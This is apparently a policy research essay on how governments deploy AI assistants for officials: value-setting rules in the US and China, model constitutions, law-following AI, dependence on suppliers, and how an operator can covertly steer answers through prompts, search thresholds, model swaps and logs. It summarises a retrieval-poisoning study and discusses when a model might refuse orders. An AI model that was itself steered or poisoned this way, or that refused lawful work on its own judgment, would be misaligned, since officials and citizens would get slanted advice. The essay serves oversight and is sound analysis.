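The *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (Executive Office of the President, July 2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers "unless those judgments are prompted by or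 otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

Most people could accept that wording, but the order also gives the president's view of what bias is. It names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and includes under that heading the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately summarised research on unconscious bias might satisfy the first principle and still be accused of breaking the second. A later president could keep both principles and name a different ideology.

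The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was made and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. For more sensitive uses, they can also ask about system prompts, filters, and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political questions. They can ask which training took place abroad and what the developer changed to satisfy a foreign government. An honest answer about foreign governments would reveal changes that a Chinese developer made to meet Chinese content rules.

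A vendor that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract and be charged for removing the model. But agencies are supposed to avoid demanding the weights where practicable, and the compulsory minimum doesn't include testing by the agency itself. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism matters most for hidden loyalties, because a vendor's summary can only include what the vendor knows and is willing to disclose.

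The rules get weaker as the government's own control over the model increases.

| How the agency got the model | What the guidance requires |
|---|---|
| Bought it, even if the agency later modifies it | Contract terms that enforce both principles |
| Downloaded it under a free, open-source licence | No contract terms, though the agency should check the model before use |
| Developed it | The agency decides whether to apply the rules, but should document training, testing, controls and user feedback |
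| Uses it in a national security system | Exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules where practicable |

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* overstates the order's reach by describing it as covering all AI systems in government. An agency could download a free model and fine-tune it to praise the president's record without breaking any contract term that the guidance requires. The guidance also lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

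The speaking notes would be allowed because the official asked for a partisan argument. The exception fits less well if an administrator puts the same slant into the system prompt. Officials who can't read that prompt would take the result for neutral advice, but the prohibition applies to developers, not to the agency's own administrators. The prohibition also protects only the person using the model. A member of Congress who later receives the text can't know what the official requested.

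### Party doctrine

China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the national planning commission, tell government departments to be guided by the ruling party's ideology, "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era." They don't explain how this guidance should change a model's answer about, say, pensions. More specific limits come from the 2023 rules on generative AI mentioned earlier, which also forbid content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

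The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public, but the guidelines close most of the gap for tools used only inside a ministry, such as drafting tools. For general tasks such as drafting documents and answering questions, departments should use only models whose providers have filed them with the internet regulator. For specialised work, such as law enforcement or predicting market risks, they may train models on their own data. They must also decide which questions a model should refuse, keep and audit logs, and draw on the news media's experience of reviewing content when they approve training data. Because Chinese news media work under party supervision, this gives people who already apply the party line a part in choosing the training data.

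Local governments have little say in any of this. Provinces may run models for the offices below them, but counties should in principle use models run by higher levels of government instead of building their own. The Cyberspace Administration of China presents this as a way to prevent waste and security risks, and there was already a lot of duplication. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from the state-run think tank CAICT, had listed more than 50 models from Chinese companies in use by provincial and local governments. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, local governments across the country rushed to install it. Within weeks, Shenzhen's Futian district announced 70 "AI employees" based on R1 for work such as checking documents and routing residents' requests.

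The guidelines don't favour DeepSeek or any other supplier, and they hardly need to, because every developer that wants to offer its model to the Chinese public has to satisfy the same regulator. A Chinese city that downloads DeepSeek's weights gains control over its data and servers, but the model's values are already close to those the state wants. A Chinese ministry may even trust R1 more because of the refusals that CrowdStrike found in its raw weights, which a European ministry would consider a defect.

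A Chinese official could easily get speaking notes in favour of a government policy from a model, but one who asked for the best argument against a policy that the party leadership had adopted as its own would probably get a refusal or a weak answer. The guidelines do list policy assessment among the uses of AI, including the study of public feedback and "potential problems", so officials may well learn from a model that a pension office is slow or that a subsidy isn't reaching farmers. Leaders would therefore hear about failures of execution more easily than about mistakes in the policy itself.

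### Charters and public drafting

The Apertus team wrote a Swiss AI Charter based on values it found in Switzerland's constitutional tradition, such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for different languages and cultures. For questions on contested subjects, a language model scored possible answers against the charter, and training favoured the higher-scoring answers. The team also surveyed a small group of Swiss residents, who mostly agreed with the principles. Agreeing with a text that experts have already written is weaker support than helping to write it. People can also easily agree with "neutrality" before they see how a model applies it to a referendum.

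The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab calls the constitution used for Thomson the Public AI Constitution and bases it on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It requires a model to be "broadly safe, broadly ethical, unbiased and impartial", to comply with relevant guidelines and to be genuinely helpful, with safety and ethics taking precedence. The constitution is public in the sense that anyone may read, use and modify it, and the lab describes it as open to contribution and debate. But its authorship is much less public, since 13 of the 14 listed authors also appear among Thomson's own authors or its core subject experts.

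This constitution guided both the experts and the models that wrote the preference pairs described earlier. Some of those pairs covered subjects where, as Chen and colleagues put it, "credible narratives diverge or states maintain institutional positions". The constitution also supplied some of the rewards in the final stage of Thomson's training, reinforcement learning.

The main test of the new values covered only geopolitical disputes, a much narrower range than the constitution does. A panel of five language models graded each answer on six criteria and voted on which way it leaned. The large gains reported earlier are good evidence that the models stopped taking one side in those disputes, at least as judged by other models, which may share blind spots. They don't show whether Thomson gives a minister's staff the right kind of help. Chen and colleagues call alignment with the constitution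 "an aspiration rather than a solved problem".

Anthropic has come closer to public authorship. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 article on AI alignment and legal interpretation, describes how the company collected suggestions from about 1,000 people through Polis, an online platform for deliberation, and reduced them to 75 principles. About half of the principles overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and tended to describe good behaviour where Anthropic's described behaviour to avoid. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that a model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so public drafting needn't make a model less capable. Anthropic still ran the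 process and turned the suggestions into a text for training, and a ministry in the same position could drop whatever it found inconvenient.

*Living constitutions* partly answers that problem by keeping the losing side's text. A drafting body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would carry a main wording and at least one minority wording, with a record of who proposed each and why. To qualify, a dissenting view would have to survive informed discussion, belong to a recognisable group and concern values, since evidence can settle disputes about facts. Outsiders could then see if the same group lost in version after version, and ask whether someone had captured the process.

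The paper also simulates the procedure on a computer, and the constitution stayed stable even when half the participating citizens acted in bad faith. That result assumes that people acting in good faith hold three quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. In a real government, the danger is much more likely to come from the committee, because whoever appoints its members can choose loyal ones. The paper openly acknowledges a version of this problem: whoever designs the procedure decides on membership and voting before any public process exists to authorise those decisions.

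Two principles in the Public AI Constitution conflict over the minister's speaking notes. Impartiality is a reason for the model to add the unions' objection, while helpfulness is a reason to write what the minister asked for. The lab's summary ranks safety and ethics first but doesn't rank these two against each other. A model trained hard towards balance might add the objection anyway, and officials would soon learn to delete it or use another tool. Under the Danish proposal, the drafters could openly record that some citizens object to one-sided writing at public expense and others think an elected minister is entitled to it, then choose a default. If they left the provision open, whoever deploys the model would make the choice, which in practice means the stack administrator.

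### The law

A government could avoid much of this drafting by making its model law-following, so that it refuses illegal orders. The great advantage is that people with a mandate already write the law. Parliament debates it in public, courts interpret it, and a new majority can change it without altering the model's weights.

Forethought lists several open questions, including which laws an AI should have to follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break one. Three kinds of case are especially hard.

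**Conflicting laws.** In a European Union country, officials must set aside a national statute that conflicts with directly applicable EU law, so a model that followed the statute would break the law. Rules about which law takes priority resolve many such conflicts, and a model can learn them, but they don't help when two legal systems each claim priority, as when a foreign court demands data that domestic law protects. *Living constitutions* proposes leaving conflicts between jurisdictions open in the model's constitution and settling them where the model is used. It argues that a text fixed during training has no authority over other countries' laws. That is sensible, but it again leaves a large decision to the people who configure the system.

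The legality of much of what governments do is unclear until a court rules. A model that refused whenever it had doubts would block ordinary work, but if it refused only when it was certain, users could easily persuade it to comply. A reasonable compromise is to have the model state its doubt and pass the matter to a human lawyer, as a careful official would. But that lawyer may work for the person giving the order. In 2002, lawyers in the US Justice Department advised that interrogation methods such as waterboarding did not amount to torture under American law, and the department withdrew its main opinion two years later. A model that deferred to official legal advice would have followed that opinion until then.

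A model trained to follow the law would also follow unjust laws. In China, it would enforce the country's content rules. The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch argued in 1946 that a statute loses its claim to obedience when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable, and a developer could train a model to apply a similar exception. But someone has to define "intolerable". The Public AI Constitution gives priority to ethics, so using it to govern a ministry's assistant could let 14 unelected authors overrule a parliament. A narrower exception seems safer. The model would be allowed to refuse to help with a grave violation of basic rights, as long as it did so openly and didn't sabotage the work. A human official would then have to do the work and answer for it. This would restore some of the check that a civil service provides, but only while there are still officials who can do the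 job without the model.

The minister's notes raise none of these problems, because the request is lawful and the model would write them. In some countries, the law limits such requests. Britain's Civil Service Code, for example, forbids officials to use public resources for party political purposes, so an assistant that followed it could write notes for a parliamentary debate but would have to refuse to write an election leaflet.

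Within that limit, the law places few restrictions on wording. It is usually lawful to write that a reform "forces people to work longer" or that it "protects pensions", and a briefing can put the minister's favourite option first without breaking any statute. Most of the slant that a civil service assistant could introduce is lawful in this way, so a government that adopts law-following AI still needs someone to decide how its model should describe a pension reform.

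## Dependence that remains outside the weights

Whatever values a government trains into its model, it still depends on outside suppliers to keep the model running. The weights are only a file, and using them takes chips, servers, other software and people with the right expertise. The government will also eventually need a better model. Any of these suppliers could withdraw, let the service get worse, inspect the data that passes through it or raise the price.

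A French parliamentary inquiry examined such risks in the spring of 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026) mostly concerns American office software and cloud services but also covers AI. Under the official French definition of digital sovereignty, described earlier, the state should control its dependence on non-European suppliers but need not end it. Ending it isn't realistic for now. Schaer, DINUM's director, told the Assemblée nationale that Europe imports nearly 80% of its digital infrastructure and technology.

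### Stopping and ageing

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* points out that the ban applied to a shared cloud service, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The episode strengthened the case for self-hosting, because Anthropic could not have switched off a copy running on a ministry's own servers.

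Parts of the French state would still be exposed to a broader order. The inquiry found Claude, Copilot, Gemini or GPT in use at several ministries, social security funds and the national employment agency. Anthropic's weaker models stayed online in June. If the order had covered them too, some of these tools would have stopped the same day, while the Assistant would have kept running.

A self-hosted model keeps working as before when it loses its supplier, but it gradually becomes outdated. Over the following months, it lacks information about new laws unless someone adds it, the software around it accumulates known security flaws, and newer models surpass it. The government has time to react, which customers of Fable didn't have.

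A cutoff can also target one person. In August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who had authorised arrest warrants against Israeli leaders. Google's representative confirmed to the inquiry that Guillou can no longer open a Gmail account, even for private use. An official who relied on an American assistant for daily work could lose access to it in the same way. Guillou also testified that two French companies, AXA and MSH International, had stopped reimbursing his medical costs, although neither the payments nor the parties had any link to the United States. French ownership alone therefore wouldn't prevent a cutoff, because a supplier with American business to protect might go further than the law requires.

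### The host and foreign law

The inquiry says that the Assistant runs Mistral's models in a SecNumCloud environment, but doesn't name the host, which is probably still Outscale. Albert API, the interface that ministries' own software uses, runs on SecNumCloud servers and on Nubo, a state cloud operated by the tax directorate. The tax directorate goes furthest towards self-hosting, running open models on its own chips in its own data centres.

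A host can cut the service off within minutes and read what passes through it. Encryption doesn't prevent the host from reading requests, because an AI assistant has to process every one. Vincent Strubel, who heads ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency behind SecNumCloud, told the inquiry that processing encrypted data requires the key to be in the cloud next to the data. Hosts have begun to offer sealed-off areas of a processor that supposedly even their own administrators can't look into, but Strubel considers these neither reliable nor general enough to replace trust in the host.

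Foreign law matters because it can compel the host. Under the American Cloud Act of 2018, investigators with a warrant or a judge's authorisation can obtain data from companies subject to US law, even if the servers are in France. SecNumCloud deals with this mainly through rules on ownership and control:

- The host must have its head office in the European Union.
- No single non-European shareholder may own more than 24% of it, and all of them together no more than 39%.
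- Non-European shareholders may not hold a veto or appoint most of the board.
- Non-European subcontractors may not have access to customers' data.
- The host must be able to run the service with its own skills.

These rules protect much better than a supplier's promise. Amazon offers customers of its European "sovereign" cloud twelve months' notice before it ends a service, and Google says it would hand over its code. The inquiry doubts that the notice clause would hold against a presidential order. Google's code would be of little use to a ministry that lacks the engineers to run it.

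But as Strubel also said, SecNumCloud protects data from third parties, not from the host. A government that distrusts its host has to use its own machines or change hosts. Seven companies had the qualification by April 2026, so France has other hosts to choose from. To move an open model, it would have to copy a file and rebuild the system around it. Moving Mistral's proprietary model would also require Mistral's agreement.

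### Chips

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the Assemblée nationale that Europe obviously can't compete in AI without depending on non-European suppliers. Chips are the clearest reason. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the processors that run large models, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. No European company sells a comparable chip in similar numbers. SecNumCloud's ownership rules apply to the company that runs the servers, but not to the makers of the processors inside them.

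Even so, an established assistant could keep running for several years under a chip embargo, because installed chips typically last that long. An embargo would immediately constrain a government that was still expanding its service. That government could make do with smaller or compressed models and older chips, or buy Chinese chips and depend on another foreign state. Europe also has some leverage, since the most advanced chip factories need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Mensch argued that sovereignty is largely a matter of such leverage, and that a continent that only imports digital services has no such leverage.

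Price is a more immediate problem than an embargo. Mensch described shortages of processors, memory, motherboards, disks and the helium used in making chips. He put the cost of renting half a graphics chip at about €10,000 a year. At that rate, an assistant that needed 500 chips would cost €10 million a year to run, nearly a fifth of DINUM's budget. If rents doubled, it would take nearly another fifth. A government that owns its chips avoids rent increases, but is exposed to higher prices when it has to replace them. DINUM owns some chips and rents others, and it pools demand from the ministries, which don't all need the chips at the same time.

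### Updates and licences

The programs that load the weights, manage the servers and connect users need security patches, even though the weights don't. Schaer distinguished three risks: a cloud service can be switched off, a product can stop receiving updates, and a licence can double in price or even rise fivefold, as had happened recently. The best-known French case is VMware, whose software lets one physical server act as several. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, licence prices rose so much that DINUM began looking for alternatives. Schaer said that a good negotiation sometimes gives enough time to plan the exit.

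Witnesses disagreed about how long a system can safely go without updates. Damien Lucas, who runs the French cloud company Scaleway, said it makes 72 updates a day, many of them for security, and did not believe anyone could manage a year without them. Philippe Limantour of Microsoft France thought it would take six months or more for the risks to become really serious, because a system has many defences and one flaw is rarely enough to get past them. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since Scaleway competes with the hybrid clouds Lucas was criticising, in which a French company operates American technology, and Microsoft supplies the technology for one of them.

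Strubel's figures seem to support Lucas. Strubel said that the number of published flaws had grown by an average of 18% a year over five years, to 50,000 a year, and that attackers exploited a third of them on the day of publication. But attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, so Strubel probably meant a third of that share. Defenders would still have no time to react to those flaws, though few of them will be in the software a given ministry uses. A model on a closed government network is also harder to reach than a public cloud. Such a system could probably survive several months without updates, but going a year without them looks reckless unless the state can write its own patches.

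It can do so if the software is open source and it has the staff. A host can satisfy every SecNumCloud ownership rule and still depend on an American publisher for updates.

A government also depends on the model's licence. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Mistral 7B, is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. Meta can end its Llama licence if a user breaks the conditions. It can also change the conditions for later models. In 2024 it withheld the rights to its first image-reading Llama models from companies based in the European Union, though this did not affect copies of Llama 2. A commercial licence like the one for the Assistant's model lasts as long as the contract. In each case, the developer has to enforce its rights through lawyers, so losing a licence is slower than losing a cloud service, but a government that respects contracts would still have to stop using the model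 once the licence ended.

Tomasz Blanc, who heads information systems at the tax directorate, described a sensible way to limit this risk. The directorate would consider proprietary models such as Mistral's only if they fit its existing system well enough that it could switch back to open models when the supplier's prices or the risks to sovereignty required it.

### Contractors

Schaer told the inquiry that the French state employs few software developers. Ministries outsource between 50% and 80% of their digital work, and in some cases 90%, despite a 2023 circular that rules out anything above 80%. The circular requires ministries that outsource between 60% and 80% to manage the work with their own officials. These figures cover digital projects in general, and the share for AI may differ.

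Contractors who maintain an AI system may be able to read its logs, edit the system prompt or replace the weights with a version they have fine-tuned. No other supplier, except perhaps the host, can change the model's answers so directly. A dishonest change would take effect with the next request. When a contractor leaves, the damage comes more slowly, often when something breaks and nobody left in the ministry knows how the system works. The alternative is to employ permanent staff, and the state began bringing some digital jobs back in-house in 2024.

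### The next model

A government that doesn't train its own models needs someone else to keep making them. For France that is mainly Mistral, which makes Mistral's ownership a public concern. Mensch testified in May 2026 that venture capital firms held less than 30% of the company, and that it had taken American investors because it could find no European ones. He said Mistral turns down offers to buy it and hopes to list its shares eventually.

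That figure would fit under SecNumCloud's 39% limit, but the comparison is rough because the limit applies to cloud hosts, not to the companies that make the models running on them. Mensch's figure also leaves out other kinds of foreign shareholder, such as Nvidia, which has invested in Mistral and makes the chips the industry depends on. An American takeover wouldn't stop the copy on French servers from running, at least while the contract lasted, but the new owner would decide who could have the next model, at what price and with what values. French law allows the government to block foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, including AI.

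Governments outside France that use Mistral's models depend on a foreign supplier. Mistral has large contracts with Luxembourg, where it is putting AI into the central administration. When discussing the company's military work, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that export controls apply to its technology because it has both civilian and military uses. Luxembourg therefore depends on French government decisions much as France would depend on US government decisions if it used Claude, although France and Luxembourg, as EU members, have far more ways to settle a dispute than France and the United States do.

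A state can lose a domestic champion to a change in business strategy as well as to a foreign buyer. Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was Germany's main hope for a language model of its own. Baden-Württemberg tried out F13, an assistant for its civil servants that used the company's models, and in 2023 Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million in funding from German industry and other backers. A year later its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was no longer enough to sustain a business, and the company shifted towards software that helps customers use AI models, including those of other developers. Aleph Alpha had stopped competing to build the best general models, though no foreign government had cut off access, and a state that had counted on it for the next one had to look elsewhere.

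The same thing could happen to Mistral, whose American competitors spend far more. France's best protection is an interface that works with any model, together with the open models that other developers publish. Mistral's Large 4 is a useful backup, but it would become outdated too if the company stopped making successors.

### Leverage over availability and over behaviour

| Supplier | What it can do | How soon it matters | Substitute | Leverage over |
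|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Stop or slow the service, read requests, raise the rent, tamper with files | Minutes | Another qualified host, or the state's own servers | Availability and behaviour |
| Chip maker | Refuse new chips or raise prices | Years for a stable service, at once for a growing one | Older chips, smaller models | Availability |
| Software publisher | Withhold updates or raise fees | Months, or days after a serious flaw | Open-source software and staff to maintain it | Mostly availability |
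| Owner of the model's licence | End the right to use the model, or charge more to renew it | The notice period or a lawsuit | A model under an irrevocable licence | Availability |
| Contractor | Leave, read logs, change the prompt or weights | At once for a change, months for lost knowledge | Permanent staff | Availability and behaviour |
| Developer of the next model | Withhold it, charge more, give it different values | One or more model generations | Another developer's open model | Behaviour, once the state installs it |

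Most of these suppliers can make a model unavailable or expensive but have no practical way to change how it describes a pension reform. Hosts and contractors with access to the files can change its descriptions. A government can detect changes to the weights with a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if even one number does. It should compute the checksum on a machine that neither the host nor the contractor controls, and check the system prompt the same way.

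Checksums don't help with a new model, because its weights are supposed to be different. The developer can't force the government to install it, but the need for a replacement can have nearly the same effect. If the old model's licence is about to expire, or officials are drifting back to ChatGPT because the Assistant has fallen behind, a ministry may adopt the successor before testing its values. The government can avoid this by keeping the old model in service until the tests are finished, if the licence allows it and there are enough chips to run both.

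## How the body that runs the stack can steer its answers

The office that runs the stack can change what a government's assistant tells officials by editing settings in the course of normal work, without retraining the model. A cloud host or contractor would have to abuse its access to do the same.

Suppose a caseworker asks a ministry's assistant whether an applicant qualifies for a housing benefit. The applicant earned €19,500 last year, and the limit is €18,000. But the applicant lost a job two months ago, and under a circular, offices use current income in such cases. A good answer would mention the circular and suggest asking for recent proof of income. If the assistant replies only that last year's income was over the limit, the reply is true, but a busy caseworker may refuse the claim.

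Not every administration allows this use. In France, the Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Charte des usages éthiques de l'IA au MI* (2026) forbids staff to use AI services, at least consumer ones, to judge eligibility for a right such as a residence permit. The department that deploys a specialised tool sets the terms for its use.

Two governments have published code that shows how such a request travels. France's Albert API is DINUM's installation of OpenGateLLM, according to *Chat completions*, a guide from Etalab, DINUM's data department. The listing for Etalab's *OpenGateLLM* (2024) shows that the code is public under the permissive MIT licence. In Britain, the government's Incubator for AI built Redbox, a chat assistant for civil servants. The Incubator retired its code in December 2025, but the trade department had already developed a separate version, now called DBT Assist, and publishes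 that code, as Dennen and Chernbumroong explain in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (2026). Redbox used commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude, so Britain did not hold the weights, but the layers around the model are much the same.

### One request, layer by layer

When the caseworker logs in, the software checks what the account is allowed to do. In OpenGateLLM, roles define permissions and usage limits, and only someone with the admin permission can manage them, according to Etalab's *Identity and Access Management*. Login rarely changes an answer by itself, but it lets an administrator target other changes. If the software can identify the caseworker's office, it can give the model different instructions for that office than for the rest.

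The application then adds the system prompt. DINUM's *Chat completions* shows that the application calling Albert API writes this prompt, so the ministry's own team chooses the wording. One sentence would be enough to change the housing answer: "Compare income with the annual limit and mention exceptions only if asked." Anyone who found this instruction could take it for an attempt to keep answers short.

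Conversations, the chatbot in the French state's office software, can read its prompt from a configuration file or a server setting, according to its *LLM Configuration* guide. One example in the guide connects to Mistral Medium at a French government address, so the Assistant may well run on Conversations' code. DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, reported in April 2025 that Redbox's developers kept their instructions to a minimum because detailed prompts had produced confusing answers. That left less room for steering, but the team released a new version more than once a week and could have changed this policy in any release.

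Document search is a subtler way to steer. An application using Albert API can set which collections to search, and DINUM's *Search* lists settings that restrict the search to certain documents or change the number of results. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, describe a self-hosted chatbot that answers citizens' questions about Portuguese public services and whose search keeps only the three best-matching passages. If three paragraphs of the main housing regulation match the caseworker's question better than the circular does, a model with this kind of search does not receive the circular.

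The trade department's Redbox used a minimum score instead. According to DBT, its team set a high threshold of 0.65 for cosine similarity, a measure that approaches 1 when two texts have similar meanings. If the circular scored 0.68, the administrator could exclude it by raising the threshold to 0.70, and could present the change as an improvement in relevance. DBT told users to check the sources that Redbox cited, but the citations list only what the search found. The caseworker would open the regulation, see the €18,000 limit and conclude that the answer was right.

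The administrator also chooses the model. DINUM's *Models* shows that one model can have several names in Albert API, so an operator can keep a name and replace the model behind it. From July to October 2026, DINUM tested DeepSeek V4 Flash as a possible replacement for the programming model it calls "openweight-code". If DINUM kept the name, every application that used it would switch to the Chinese model. DINUM handled the trial openly. It warned that the model might censor answers, asked for feedback and recommended the model only for writing code. Using it only for code may still be risky, since CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive phrases made the older DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code.

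At each step of an answer, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Conversations lets the operator add a number, called a logit bias, to any token's score. At the standard setting for randomness, adding b multiplies that token's odds by e^b. If the model would begin its sentence about the circular with "However" 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1), a bias of −5 divides those odds by about 148 and lowers the probability to about 1%. Logit bias is a far less practical way to hide a circular than prompts or document search, because the model can make the same point with another word.

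Filters can stop a question before the model answers it. Branco and colleagues' chatbot retrieves up to ten titles and asks the model whether the question fits any of them. If it doesn't, the chatbot tells the user that the subject is outside its expertise. If an administrator deleted the titles about changes of income, an assistant built this way might refuse questions about them.

Some assistants can also use tools, such as a connection to a tax database. An assistant that lost permission to look up current income would have to rely on last year's figure. Conversations has a list of permitted tools for each model, including web search. DINUM's *Guides pratiques* state that the Assistant searches the web through Brave, an American search engine, so a foreign company's ranking already influences which pages the model reads.

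Finally, the system may record the exchange. Etalab's documentation for OpenGateLLM lists configuration settings that turn monitoring on or off and control how detailed the logs are. Turning these off wouldn't affect the caseworker's answer, but it could remove the evidence that someone had changed another layer.

| Layer | Possible change | Who could make it | Whom it would affect | What record it would leave |
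|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Give one benefits office different settings | Account administrator | That office | An entry in the account database |
| System prompt | Mention exceptions only if asked | The application's team, or anyone who can edit server settings | All users of the application | Version history if the prompt is in the code, possibly nothing if it is a server setting |
| Document search | Remove the circular or raise the threshold | Whoever manages the collection or the search | Everyone who asks about changes of income | A deletion or settings log, if the operator keeps one |
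| Choice of model | Put another model behind the same name | The interface's administrators | All applications that use the name | A new entry in the model list, if the operator updates it |
| Generation | Make certain words less likely | The application's team | All users of that model in the application | Configuration history |
| Filters | Treat changes of income as out of scope | The application's team | Everyone who asks about them | A refusal that users can see |
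| Tool permissions | Withdraw access to current income | The application's team or the database's owner | All users of the tool | A permission change, possibly in two systems |
| Logging | Stop recording or delete early | The operations team | Anyone who later investigates | A gap in the logs |

The person who makes a change often also controls the record of it. A single change can also affect a very large number of answers. If all million officials entitled to use France's Assistant wrote as often as the trial users did, they would send about eight million messages a month, and a new system prompt would apply to every one. A tool with few users can matter just as much if their work goes to ministers. DBT Assist's Submissions Checker reviews the arguments and evidence in documents before officials send them to a minister, so whoever writes its instructions influences what counts as a well-argued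 submission.

### What the public can see

The published code lets outsiders learn what an administrator is able to change. It seldom lets them learn what the administrator has changed.

Prompts are the best example of how the operator can steer a system's answers. Conversations includes a default prompt in its code, but its guide advises operators to create a separate configuration for the live service. Redbox's settings were also partly outside its code; according to its README, an administrator could change the AI settings, including the choice of model, in the running application.

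Document collections are harder to examine. DINUM's *Collections* shows that Albert API requires an access key even to list them, so a citizen or journalist can't check whether the collection the caseworker's assistant searches includes the housing circular. DINUM publishes descriptions of its models, with warnings like the one about DeepSeek. Its public *Changelog* for Albert API covers changes to the interface and its documentation, but not to the prompts ministries use or the documents they search. The *Changelog*'s reference to an official log of software releases was still marked as needing verification.

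Neither country publishes the logs of officials' conversations, for good reason, since they may contain confidential drafts and personal data. The refused applicant could still ask how the ministry reached its decision. DINUM tells officials to keep a record when AI helps with an important decision, such as granting or refusing aid. The record should include the tool, the result it proposed, the final decision, and the criteria and reasons. This is useful, but it leaves out the system prompt, the model version and the documents the search found, so a court could learn that the assistant had recommended a refusal without being able to find out why.

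### How far prompts and sources move answers

Some of the best public evidence on system prompts comes from Grok. In May 2025 Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its prompt. By July the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. A few lines of instructions can change the political slant of a model's answers, though not always in the direction their author wants.

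In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues tested whether planted documents could change a model's answers. For each question, they wrote five false passages designed to produce a particular wrong answer and added them to a collection of millions of texts that the models searched. The models then gave that wrong answer about 90% of the time. The study was about outside attackers, who have to slip false passages into a collection, whereas an administrator can add documents openly or leave some out. The experiment didn't test omissions, but a model is unlikely to know a ministry's internal rule if the circular that sets it out is missing from the collection.

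A slanted model can influence what people write and think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant set up to favour one side were about twice as likely to argue for that side as those without an assistant, and their own opinions shifted towards it in a survey afterwards. Most of them did not notice the bias.

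Fisher, Feng and colleagues studied decisions closer to government work in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). They recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans and, in one task, asked them to divide a city's spare money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants discussed their choices with a chatbot, which in some groups had hidden instructions to answer as a radical Democrat or Republican. After about five messages on average, people tended to shift their budgets towards the biased chatbot's party, even when it was not their own. Those who knew more about AI shifted less.

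Officials may be harder to sway. For a 2023 article on algorithmic advice in the public sector, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no sign that they followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made participants wary. The result is good evidence against the idea that officials defer to a computer just because it is a computer. It is less reassuring about the housing claim, since a caseworker who trusts the assistant only as much as an experienced colleague might still accept an answer that cites the right regulation.

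### Logs that watch the staff

An investigator would need logs to prove that someone had steered the housing answers. Managers could use the same logs to watch their staff, and the two British versions of Redbox dealt with this problem differently.

The trade department stored a copy of every interaction. Members of the product team, data scientists, evaluators and relevant senior data leaders could request access if they had a valid reason. The department acknowledged that the type, tone and content of a person's interactions over time might identify them. The central version kept data for 30 days before deleting it, and DSIT stated that the data was "not accessible, even to administrators". But DSIT also reported that developers reviewed users' ratings every month and examined the responses, so staff must have seen at least some of the text. If nobody could read the rest, it was protected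 from managers but also unavailable to investigators.

Even logs without any text can show how an official uses the assistant. According to Etalab, OpenGateLLM stores the cost of each request and deducts it from the user's budget. The sample log format also includes the time and the user's network address. Such data could show that one official in a small unit used the assistant heavily the night before a leak.

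The text is much more sensitive, because officials may ask an assistant whether an instruction is lawful, how to report misconduct, or what the best arguments are against their minister's reform. A political adviser who could search those questions would know who had doubts before anyone had objected. Officials who suspect that their questions are being searched will stop asking them, or will ask ChatGPT on their own phones, the habit France introduced the Assistant to end.

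An auditor investigating the housing answers would need the question, the answer, the prompt, the model version and the retrieved documents, but rarely the caseworker's name. A superior looking for critics would need the name most of all. Removing names therefore gives caseworkers some protection without hindering most audits, but a question about an unusual case can still identify the person who asked it.

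### The same change through a thousand officials

Without an assistant, a minister who wanted offices to stop applying the circular would have to tell the people who apply it. The minister could withdraw it openly, which is legitimate if the law allows it, and then face questions from parliament, unions and applicants' lawyers. To stop its use quietly, the minister would have to ask a thousand caseworkers to ignore a rule still in force. Some would ask for the order in writing, and others would go on applying the circular.

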